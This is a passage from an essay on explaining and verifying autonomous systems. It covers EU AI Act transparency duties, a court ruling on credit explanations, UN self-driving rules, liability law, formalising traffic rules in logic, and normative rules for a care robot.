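Some researchers want the system to adapt to the individual. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes a program that keeps a model of its listener, updates it from the listener's feedback and uses it to choose the next explanation. Steyvers, Mayer and Ayoub, in *A Cognitive Framework for Timely AI Communication*, propose that a system infer a user's hidden state of mind to decide when to offer help. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, studies how to give different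 drivers enough time to take over.

Adapting explanations to each driver could help those who don't understand a fixed message. But the guarantee would then also depend on how accurately the car assesses each driver, and researchers would have to measure how often it is wrong. Relying on drivers to say whether they had understood would repeat the mistake of confusing a feeling of understanding with actual understanding. Their answers to a short question about where the hazard is would be better evidence, but a car with 10 seconds to hand over control has no time to ask. It could ask after the drive and adjust its explanations for next time.

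## What laws, courts and standards require of explanations and proofs

An engineer who wants to prove that enough drivers understand a message needs a threshold, such as 95%, but laws rarely set one. Legal duties to explain mostly concern decisions about loans, jobs and public services, while the rules for self-driving cars focus on safety. Both use terms such as "sufficiently transparent" and "unreasonable risk", which someone must define precisely before a program can check them.

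### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems. These include safety components of the products listed in Annex I and systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

*Article 13* of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must be both concise and complete, which is often difficult. *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. *Article 86* gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly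 affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. One reason was that technical standards setting out precisely how companies could comply were late.

Article 86 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, the date also given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can enforce the right to an explanation before then. Most systems already on the market by that date will also be exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly.

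Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to cars, because vehicles have their own approval rules, which are listed in Section B of Annex I. One of these provisions, Article 109, requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles, but it doesn't give drivers a right to an explanation. The July amendment also moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, into Section B, but the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

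Article 86 does not help road users either, because Annex III does not list self-driving cars. It does list safety components used in managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes them, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded*. A driver kept waiting at roadworks by a roadside controller would therefore have no right to an explanation under this article, whereas a job applicant rejected because of a high-risk system's output could have one. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that even where Article 86 applies, its practical effect may be limited because data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

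An engineer can turn some of these duties into a specification. Article 14 mentions a stop button that halts the system in a safe state, and a model checker can verify that pressing the button always does so. Most of the other duties concern what people understand. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis that found the Act too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the dilemma this creates for testing human oversight: a checklist is cheap but may not reveal whether the oversight works, while experiments with the people involved are expensive and depend heavily on the setting.

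### What the EU's highest court expects of an explanation

The older right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for an explanation, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court as case C-203/22.

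*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its judgment, states that a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this requirement, but it may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

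The ruling comes close to Schwammberger's two standards. An explanation has to be true of the procedure that produced the decision, not just plausible, and the customer has to be able to understand it, so a provably correct formula is not enough. However, the ruling does not require proof, and a company could meet the first standard with ordinary documentation.

The Court's suggestion about different data is a counterfactual, like those in the hiring example, and it leaves a similar choice open. Suppose a company divides a customer's monthly income in euros by 100, subtracts 5 for each missed payment, and requires a score of at least 20. A customer with an income of €2,300 and one missed payment scores 18. An income of €2,500 would have been enough, and so would a clean payment record. A program can prove both statements, but it cannot determine from the ruling which one to give the customer.

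The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court. That body then decides, case by case, how much the customer may see. In the auction example, the engineer instead settled the conflict between privacy and explainability in advance by choosing which signals to send.

The ruling has little effect on a car that brakes for roadworks, because braking is not a decision about a person. It is more relevant to an insurer that automatically sets a driver's premium from the car's data.

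### The levels of IEEE 7001

The standard IEEE 7001-2021, from an international engineering association, is more specific about who needs what information. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for several groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certification agencies and auditors, incident investigators, and lawyers and other advisers in litigation. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency*. Applied to the car at the roadworks, the levels for users look roughly like this:

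| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual or similar information | A page explains that the car hands over control at roadworks |
| 2 | Interactive training | The driver practises a handover in a simulator |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | The driver presses a button and hears "Roadworks ahead" |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if ...?" | The driver asks what the car would do in thick fog |
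| 5 | Continuous explanations that adapt to the user | The car announces the roadworks in more or less detail, depending on the driver |

Engineers can easily specify that these functions exist, for example by requiring that "whenever the driver presses the button, an explanation starts within one second". Checking whether the explanation is correct is harder. Winfield and colleagues define transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a behaviour and meaningful to its recipient, so a button that gives false reasons should not qualify for level 3.

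A higher level does not guarantee better understanding. Level 5 could distract a driver who has to steer, and Bairy and Fränzle's calculations suggest that explanations also add to a passenger's workload. The standard is voluntary, and developers and their customers have to decide which level each group needs.

### From fixed limits to safety cases

UN Regulation No. 157 gives numbers that an engineer can copy into a specification, such as the 4 seconds before a transition demand must escalate. It also requires the car to record the type of reason for each demand, such as an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure. This helps investigators, but "unplanned event" does not distinguish roadworks from an accident. To check whether the display showed the true reason, a monitor would need a more detailed log than the regulation requires.

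The newest United Nations rules rely less on such numbers. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the first global regulations for fully self-driving vehicles went to a vote on 24 June 2026 and take effect in January 2027. There are two parallel texts. One is a UN Regulation (number 185, according to the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which participating countries have to put into their own law.

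The new rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and provide structured evidence that the automation poses no "unreasonable risk", according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Manufacturers must also test the vehicles virtually, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the technical regulation. UN News (2026) reports that virtual tests count only if the simulator meets strict credibility criteria.

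The central document is the safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a co-chair of the drafting group explained before the vote that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

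The rules do not require formal proof, but a manufacturer can include one in its safety case. A proof that the car keeps a safe distance would support one part of the safety argument. The manufacturer would still need brake tests to support the proof's assumptions about braking, and an auditor could reject the argument if those tests covered only dry roads.

The new rules also require clear guidance on how the automation works and what its limits are, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. This requirement resembles the lower levels of IEEE 7001. Such guidance prepares drivers in general but does not explain particular actions, such as why the car has just braked.

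Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a similar approach. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally". A car meets the legal part of this test if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low, so the manufacturer does not have to prove that it will never commit one. Ministers must also issue safety principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

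The Act makes it a crime for the responsible company to give the authorities false information about safety or withhold relevant information. A company that submitted a proof while concealing that one of the proof's assumptions was false would therefore risk prosecution.

The Act does not give passengers a general right to an explanation. While the Law Commission was preparing the reform, the National Physical Laboratory recommended that automated decisions be explainable after an incident and that cars store the relevant data. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, quote this advice but find it lacks detailed requirements. They also consider existing rules on explanation too general for self-driving cars, because the rules do not specify what a passenger, an insurer or an investigator needs.

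### Disclosure and presumed defects

Approval rules apply before an accident and liability rules after one. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

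Proving a defect in a self-driving car is difficult without its data and software. If claimants present enough evidence to make their case plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present complex evidence in an easily understandable form, which may be the closest the directive comes to a duty to explain.

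The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product violates a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies to complex products. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its causal role, even after disclosure, they need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

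A formal proof could help with the rebuttal. If a claimant alleges that the braking software froze, a proof that the software always responds within 50 milliseconds is good evidence against the claim, provided the same version was running on working hardware. But a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, even if it meets its specification. For example, Uber's one-second pause before braking was part of the specification.

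Proofs can also help claimants. If the manufacturer has to disclose its list of assumptions, and one of them is "pedestrians cross only at crosswalks", the claimant can argue that the engineers had considered the danger of pedestrians crossing elsewhere and left it out of the proof. If the car records exactly why it acted, the manufacturer can argue that the claimant faces no excessive difficulty in proving a defect, but the same record may prove the defect.

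### What lawyers need to know

*A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, by a lawyer and two computer scientists (Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger), compares what explanation methods offer with what courts need after someone has suffered harm. It was written before the EU adopted the new directive, but the basic questions remain the same. A claim against a producer requires a defect that caused the harm, and a claim against a user usually requires a breach of duty that caused it.

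To see how this differs from a driver's explanation, suppose that a low-fuel warning occupies the display and delays a transition demand by 1.5 seconds. The driver takes the wheel just before the roadworks and hits a barrier. "Roadworks ahead" was a suitable message for the driver, who had to act at once. A court has months to consider the case and needs answers to other questions:

| Issue | Question about the crash | Where the answer might come from |
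|---|---|---|
| Causation | Would the driver have missed the barrier with another 1.5 seconds? | The car's log and a reconstruction |
| Defect | How often do cars of this model issue late demands? | Failure rates for the whole fleet |
| The driver's fault | Could the driver rely on the car, and did it ask for help clearly enough? | Advertising, the manual and the messages on the display |
| Foreseeability | Did the manufacturer know that a warning could delay a demand? | Risk assessments and the results of model checking |
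| Alternatives | Could the demand have interrupted the warning? | Other designs that were feasible at the time |

The car could answer few of these questions alone. Its log covers one journey, while the fleet's failure rate and the manufacturer's risk assessments are in company files. IEEE 7001's requirements for litigation also emphasise such files, including audit trails and risk assessments.

Buiten and colleagues point out that courts need "second-order explanations", which concern the explanations users received before and during the event. If the display was blank when the driver needed to act, the driver is less likely to be at fault. The car should therefore store the exact text of each message and the time it appeared.

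The legal test for causation also differs from the logical ones. Under the legal test, as Buiten and colleagues describe it, a breach of duty must have "materially contributed" to the event. In the crash above, the driver's slow response and the late demand may both have contributed, and a court can hold more than one party responsible. A program that reports a single minimal cause could omit the one that matters for the claim. Buiten and colleagues add that current counterfactual methods do not separate causation from correlation well enough, but could become valuable in court if researchers solved this problem.

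A technically accurate explanation can fail to answer the legal question. Buiten and colleagues note that in a discrimination case, a court asks whether the outcome violated the right not to suffer discrimination, and evidence of biased training data does not answer that question. In a case about an autonomous car, a court may be able to decide without knowing exactly what happened inside the system, by considering whether the producer tested the car for the conditions in which it operated and advertised it responsibly.

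Buiten and colleagues do not want producers to escape liability by saying that nobody knows why an AI system acted as it did. They suggest that courts judging whether a product is defective could consider whether a more explainable design was reasonably available. This would give manufacturers a strong reason to build explainable cars. It could also push them towards less safe designs if those were easier to explain, so a court would have to compare the designs on both safety and explainability.

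### Translating a traffic rule

Courts and safety cases both need to establish whether a car obeyed the traffic rules. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty from 1968, requires a driver behind another vehicle to keep a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. To turn this into temporal logic, an engineer can translate one phrase at a time:

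1. "Keep" means that the requirement always holds, so the formula begins with G.
2. "Behind another vehicle" becomes *following*, which is true if there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane.
3. "Sufficient distance" becomes gap > d, where d is the minimum safe gap.

The result is:

G(following → gap > d)

The formula is easy to read but too strict. If another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the car behind violates the rule immediately through no fault of its own. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), who translated German motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, therefore give the car behind a limited time to restore the gap. With a limit of 3 seconds, the formula becomes:

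G((following ∧ ¬O₃ cut-in) → gap > d)

O₃ means "at some time in the last 3 seconds", and the choice of 3 seconds affects safety. In the earlier example of two cars at 130 km/h, with braking limits of 6 and 9 metres per second squared, the safe gap was about 54 metres. This gap shrinks as the car behind slows. If that car brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it slows to 114 km/h in 3 seconds and needs a gap of only about 27 metres, which it has just reached. With a limit of 1 second, it would have to brake at more than 5 metres per second squared, which could surprise the driver behind it.

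The number d is harder to settle, because "sufficient" depends on what might happen. German law is slightly more precise than the treaty. It requires a gap that is "as a rule" large enough to stop behind the vehicle in front, even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The table shows several readings of "sufficient" at 130 km/h:

| Reading | Gap |
|---|---|
| Germany's steeper fines start below a quarter of the speedometer reading, in metres | 32.5 m |
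| The car reacts in 0.5 seconds, with the braking limits above | 54 m |
| German rule of thumb: half the speedometer reading, in metres | 65 m |
| A human reacts in 1 second, with the same braking limits | 72 m |
| The car reacts in 0.5 seconds, but the vehicle in front stops almost at once | 127 m |

All five distances are defensible for some purpose. The threshold for a fine marks clearly dangerous driving, the rule of thumb is easy to remember, and the largest gap protects against a crash ahead. A proof that the car keeps a 54-metre gap shows that the car satisfies one reading of the rule, but a lawyer could still argue for another.

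### What published translations do with open terms

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, including a professor of law, wrote German overtaking rules in logic using abstract statements such as "keeps a safe distance". They then defined each statement in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations, and used a theorem prover to produce a verified monitor. This separation makes legal review easier, because a lawyer who disagrees with the definition of a safe distance can ask for a new one without changing the rest of the rule.

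Maierhofer and colleagues used legislation and court decisions to translate traffic rules into formulas, which they tested on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. A formula that most careful drivers violate is probably a bad translation of the rule, so such recordings can help find errors. But they cannot show that a translation is right, because many drivers follow too closely.

German law also forbids drivers to brake hard without a "compelling reason" when another vehicle is following them. Maierhofer and colleagues define braking as unjustified, roughly, if a car brakes much harder than the vehicle ahead of it when the gap between them is already safe. Under a definition like this, a car that brakes hard for a deer violates the rule unless someone has added deer to the list of accepted reasons. Fallen branches and a person waving for help would also have to be added.

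The United Nations has made a similar choice for "competent and careful" driving. Guidance in Regulation No. 157 models a human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that a car cutting in is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. Engineers can use this model to calculate which collisions that driver would have avoided. The British Act uses almost the same words but gives no numbers.

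### Who may choose the numbers

An engineer can calculate what follows from a braking limit, but has no special authority to decide how much risk other road users should bear. A legislature has that authority and can delegate it to a regulator. Regulation No. 157 sets minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h, such as the distance driven in 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. Above that speed, it refers to each country's traffic rules.

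Standards bodies can narrow the choice. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model must include, such as a limit on how hard the vehicle in front might brake, but leaves others to set the values. Courts make the final decision, and after an accident they may reject a manufacturer's interpretation of "sufficient".

If none of these bodies sets a number in advance, the manufacturer's engineers do, because the car cannot drive without one. Explanations raise the same problem. A regulator could define "clear" as a message that at least 95% of drivers understand, and accept a test in which 59 randomly chosen drivers all understand it. Someone would still have to justify letting up to one driver in twenty misunderstand.

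### The case for leaving terms open

Many lawyers see vagueness as useful. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have an "open texture", because legislators cannot foresee every case and have not decided what they would want in the unforeseen ones. His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but whether it covers roller skates or a toy car depends on what the rule is for.

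A driver may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, or ignore a red light because a police officer is waving traffic through. A court can consider what was reasonable in the circumstances, including circumstances nobody had imagined. A fixed number also gives manufacturers a reason to design to the limit. If the law required at least 32.5 metres, a car could keep 33 metres in heavy rain and still comply.

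Engineers can reply that when the law leaves a term open, a human driver can judge each situation afresh, but a self-driving car applies a number or a trained network that someone fixed beforehand. Leaving the law vague moves the decision from a public body to a company, where few people can examine it.

There is also an economic argument for precision. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that a precise rule costs more to write than a vague standard but less to apply each time. Precise rules are therefore worth writing for situations that occur often and resemble one another, such as following another car, which a large fleet does millions of times a day. They are harder to justify for rare situations, such as a person in a costume directing traffic.

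Logic can also accommodate some exceptions. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose "rulebooks", which rank rules so that a car breaks a less important rule when it must to obey a more important one. A car could then cross the solid line to avoid hitting someone. This handles conflicts between rules that engineers have written down, but Hart's objection still applies to considerations they left out.

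The engineers have the stronger argument for common, measurable situations, and the lawyers for rare ones. The law can keep "sufficient distance" as the final test and require manufacturers to publish the number they use and their reasons for it. A theorem prover suits this arrangement because one proof can cover every permitted braking limit. If a court later decides that 54 metres was too short because worn tyres are common, the manufacturer can change one constant without repeating the proof. It still has to test whether longer gaps lead more drivers to cut in.

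## How formal verification, human factors and law divide the work

If a court rejected a manufacturer's safe following distance, the response would need lawyers, engineers and specialists in human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and act when they use machines. Explaining a take-over request needs the same specialists. It is less clear how they should share the work, because the evidence comes mostly from workshops, surveys and a few joint projects.

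### Two workshops

In June 2024, about 30 people met for five days at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands to discuss how to engineer reliable autonomous systems. Farrell and colleagues published the results in June 2026. The organisers wanted to unite researchers in formal methods with those working on software agents and robots, and they also invited people from industry. The participant list gives institutions, nearly all of them universities or research institutes, but not professions. Nothing suggests that lawyers or psychologists played much part, yet the participants concluded that reliable autonomy also needs expertise in human factors and regulation.

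The participants called explainability a central requirement for systems in real use, but warned that existing modelling languages struggle to express social, legal and ethical properties. This warning is an expert opinion, as is their warning that non-functional requirements are hard to verify. Farrell and colleagues do not count how often engineers have tried and failed. The opinion carries some weight because many of the participants develop formal methods for a living. But a list of unsolved problems also helps a field win research grants, which the organisers openly hoped to do.

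Their most useful advice is to ask first which questions formal methods suit. They expect strong guarantees for selected components or layers of decision-making, and a combination of proof, testing, simulation, monitoring and structured safety arguments elsewhere. A model checker is well suited to checking whether the car at the roadworks can hand over while the display is still blank, but not whether the driver knows where to look.

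The participants also filled in a blank roadmap in three groups. Farrell and colleagues merged the answers and added a list of deliverables:

| Period | Deliverables |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | Benchmark case studies, standard terminology, scoring rubrics and templates for evidence |
| 10 to 20 years | Languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees, automatically generated monitors, reusable patterns for assurance cases, and tools that work together |
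| More than 20 years | Systems that verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators, and certified systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning |

The United Nations rules that require a safety case for self-driving cars take effect in January 2027, roughly a decade before the roadmap expects reusable patterns for safety arguments. Some of the roadmap's technical items may arrive much sooner than planned, since AI can already write many proofs. AI may not speed up standard terminology and regulatory acceptance as much, because they depend on people agreeing.

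Two months before the Lorentz workshop, the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl hosted a more mixed group. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 participants, nearly half of them from companies such as Waymo, Bosch and Nvidia. One worked for the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, and another, William Widen, is a law professor. The programme included ethics, regulation and how safe is safe enough.

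This group did not agree on minimum requirements for explainability. Participants noted that an engineer, an accident investigator, a company's managers, the media and the public may each need a different explanation, and that different people within a company may be responsible for providing these explanations. They thought the field would first have to agree on a vocabulary.

The two groups mostly agreed on formal methods. The Dagstuhl participants said that a proof of safety depends on its context, and expected formal methods to help most with safety monitors, decision-making and path planning. They thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. Recent verification competitions suggest that this was too pessimistic for narrow properties, though not for a property such as "recognises every pedestrian".

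The seminar followed a confidentiality rule, so Troubitsyna and colleagues do not say who held which opinion. Readers cannot tell whether the lawyer and the engineers agreed about explanations or sat in different sessions. Only one of the 38 participants was a law professor, and one person's views are little evidence of how lawyers in general see the problem.

### What practitioners find difficult

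For *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2020), Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed 216 professionals online, mostly in Europe and North America. Respondents saw formal methods as useful and intended to use them more, but found them hard to use. The main obstacles included a lack of skills and education, and the difficulty of applying the methods to large systems. In *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol asked 130 specialists what prevents wider use in industry. Roughly seven in ten blamed engineers' lack of training.

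Both samples probably overrepresent people who like formal methods, because engineers who gave up on them have little reason to answer a survey about them. Experts may also find it easier to blame other people's training than their own tools. Both surveys predate AI that writes proofs, which should reduce the skill an engineer needs. Neither survey was about explanations, so they only help to show why many engineers do without proofs.

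### Writing a rule for a care robot

The best-documented method for writing specifications across disciplines is for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) requirements. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular situations and do not set its overall goals.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It can help cook pasta and can call for help after a fall. The project chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

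Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, engineers, regulators and users can all take part in writing the rules. The rule about falls shows the steps:

1. The group chooses a principle, here respect for the user's autonomy.
2. It looks for something observable that can stand in for the principle, here whether the user agrees to a call for help.
3. It links this to something the robot can detect. ALMI can ask the user and recognise the spoken answer.
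4. It writes a rule in the form "when this happens, then do that within a certain time, unless some condition holds".

The "unless" part often contains the ethics. Two of ALMI's rules are, in plain words:

| When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) |
| A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not agree. Then do not call for 4 minutes |

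Both rules look sensible, but they can conflict. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by the third minute after the fall, while the second forbids any call until the fourth. A model checker finds this case automatically. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. (Their list of rules gives the original ban as four minutes, but their discussion gives it as three.)

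The shorter ban works only if the robot responds promptly to the alarm. If the user falls and refuses help after the alarm has sounded for 90 seconds without the robot calling, the ban will outlast the remaining 30 seconds. The engineers could prevent this by also requiring the robot to call within one minute of an alarm whenever no ban applies.

A second tool compares the rules with the robot's purpose and finds a worse problem. The rule about falls forbids the robot to call for help without the user's agreement, which an unconscious user cannot give, so the robot cannot call when the user needs help most. The revised rule applies the ban only if the user is responsive. This ethical rule changes the robot's engineering, because the robot now needs a way to test responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

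Mistakes can return when engineers next build the rules into the robot. Calinescu and colleagues describe a software safeguard that blocks the call after a fall unless the user agrees or another rule, such as the one about smoke, takes priority. Their description doesn't include whether the user is responsive, so an engineer who followed it literally would again leave an unconscious person without help.

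Finally, engineers model the robot's design, and a model checker tests the model against the rules. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) helped to develop the framework for this step. In the example, the engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The model checker outputs a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon its errand and another two to get the user's agreement and call, so the call comes five minutes after the fall, one minute past the limit set by the rule.

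### 233 rules and 20 conflicts

ALMI was one of nine systems in Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. The others included a robot that helps people dress, a drone that treats diseased trees, and a system that keeps drivers attentive while they share control with an automated car. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in teams of two to five and reviewed them by hand. Other researchers then ran the rules through a tool and discussed the results with each team. The teams decided which of the tool's warnings were relevant and repaired the rules.

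| Problem | What it means | Relevant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that the team wanted to prevent | 38 |
| Conflict | In some situation, nothing the system does can satisfy all the rules | 20 |
| Redundancy | A rule adds nothing to the others | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules stop the system from doing its job | 2 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results and total 68, although its abstract gives 62. The teams rejected six more warnings as irrelevant.

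The teams missed all 20 conflicts in their own review because each arose only in a narrow set of circumstances. The tool took less than a minute per system. This is good evidence that a computer can find mistakes that a mixed group of careful people will miss.

Of the nine systems, the one for keeping drivers attentive is the closest to a car that hands control back to its driver. It had only 28 rules but eight of the 20 conflicts, more than any other system. It also had both cases of over-restriction, which blocked two of its main purposes. One of its problems was too complex for the team to resolve in the session. This is only one system, but rules that depend on both a car and a driver may be unusually hard to get right.

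The study provides weaker evidence about whether the rules were good. All the rule writers were also authors of the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the tool's developers. The study had no comparison group using another method. The tool could check only for dangers that the teams had thought to describe, and a set of rules can pass every check while reflecting the values of a few academics.

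The wider evidence for the method also comes from a small group of researchers. *ASE 2023 Tutorial, Luxembourg* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) lists three tutors from a computer science department and one from a law school, and all four also co-wrote the study of 233 rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes the tool in more detail, reports a preliminary study with eight people.

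Non-specialists also need help reading the results. Feng and colleagues' tool highlights the conflicting parts of the rules, and the teams found this useful. A model checker's raw output is much harder to read, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents a program that explains it with a language model. That could let a lawyer work without an engineer's help, but an incorrect explanation might lead the lawyer to fix the wrong rule.

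### Sociability, a property without a specification

SLEEC rules work when a group can find something observable to stand in for a principle. In *Explaining Themselves and Making Friends*, Schwammberger, Bairy and Bruno propose sociability, a property for which nobody has yet found such a stand-in. They define it as a system's capability for appropriate social behaviour, together with traits such as approachability, responsiveness and adaptability. They treat it as an extra-functional property and argue that robots and cars will need it to fit into different societies.

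The plan is to collect notions of sociability from research on how people interact with robots, derive requirements for social rules, and add these to the rulebooks that autonomous systems already use. Models of human attention would help a system interpret how people react, and self-explanation would help people understand the social purpose of a system's actions. If a delivery robot stopped in a doorway, for example, someone might think it was blocking the way until it explained that it was letting them through first.

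The proposal is a short outline for a talk and contains no rules or experiments. Schwammberger and colleagues themselves say that formalising human behaviour and social norms is an unsolved problem, because what counts as acceptable depends on culture and context.

Suppose a team defines "approachable" as "stops at least 1.2 metres from a person and turns to face them". A model checker could verify that the robot follows this rule, but the proof would not show whether a given person would find the distance cold or intrusive. Human-factors researchers would have to test the distance in every setting where the robot would work, and they might find that no single distance suits everyone.

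In another joint project, Abeywickrama and colleagues, who include two psychologists and a sociologist, deliberately postponed formalisation until researchers better understand what a trustworthy system requires. One of their examples is social identity, the sense of belonging to a group. It makes people more willing to help one another in an emergency, but nobody knows how to represent it in software. Waiting is sensible for a property like this, but teams can start formalising explanations that have a clear cause and a deadline now.

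### The take-over request as an assurance case

An assurance case works like a safety case but can concern any property, such as explainability. Engineers usually start with one main claim and divide it into smaller ones until they can attach evidence to each. For the car at the roadworks, the main claim could be "The car explains its take-over request in time". This claim applies to motorways the car is approved for, at speeds up to 130 km/h.

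The claim divides into five parts:

| Claim | Who is responsible | Evidence | What they need from others | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message names the true cause | Formal verification | A proof that each message appears only when its own rule triggers the demand, plus tests of the sensors | Wording that drivers understand; a list of the causes that the law distinguishes | "Roadworks ahead" can appear when the real reason is an unfastened seat belt |
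| The message meets its deadline | Formal verification | A proof about a timed automaton, using measured delays | Drivers' response times; the minimum times in the regulations | A low-fuel warning can delay the message in a rare case that no test drive includes |
| Drivers understand the message | Human factors | An experiment in which a representative sample of drivers have to locate the hazard | A display with realistic delays; the success rate that the regulator expects | Engineers assume that a driver who looks at the text understands it |
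| The explanation satisfies the law | Law | A written interpretation of each duty, with reasons for every number chosen | The proof's assumptions in plain language; the failure rate from the experiment | Engineers might lock the steering wheel until the text appears, which the rules forbid |
| The car keeps a usable record | Law, with software engineers | A policy on what to store, for how long and who may see it, plus a proof that every demand creates an entry | A list of what the car can log; the details that affect how people read a message | After a crash, nobody can check whether the message was true or on time |

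The first claim needs to be split again into a claim about the car's decision, which a proof can support, and a claim about its camera, which needs tests. If the case combined the two, a reader might think the proof covered the camera.

The claims also depend on one another. Suppose an experiment finds that some drivers steer towards the closed lane because "Roadworks ahead" does not specify which lane is closed. The human-factors team suggests "Roadworks, left lane closed". The camera now has to identify the closed lane, and the engineers have to prove that the message names the same lane as the car's data. If the longer message takes an extra 0.6 seconds to derive, the preparation time in the earlier example rises from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, still within the 2.1 seconds available. The record has to include the lane, and the lawyers have to consider what happens if the car names the wrong one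 and a driver steers into the works. Finally, the human-factors team has to repeat its experiment, because both the wording and the delay have changed.

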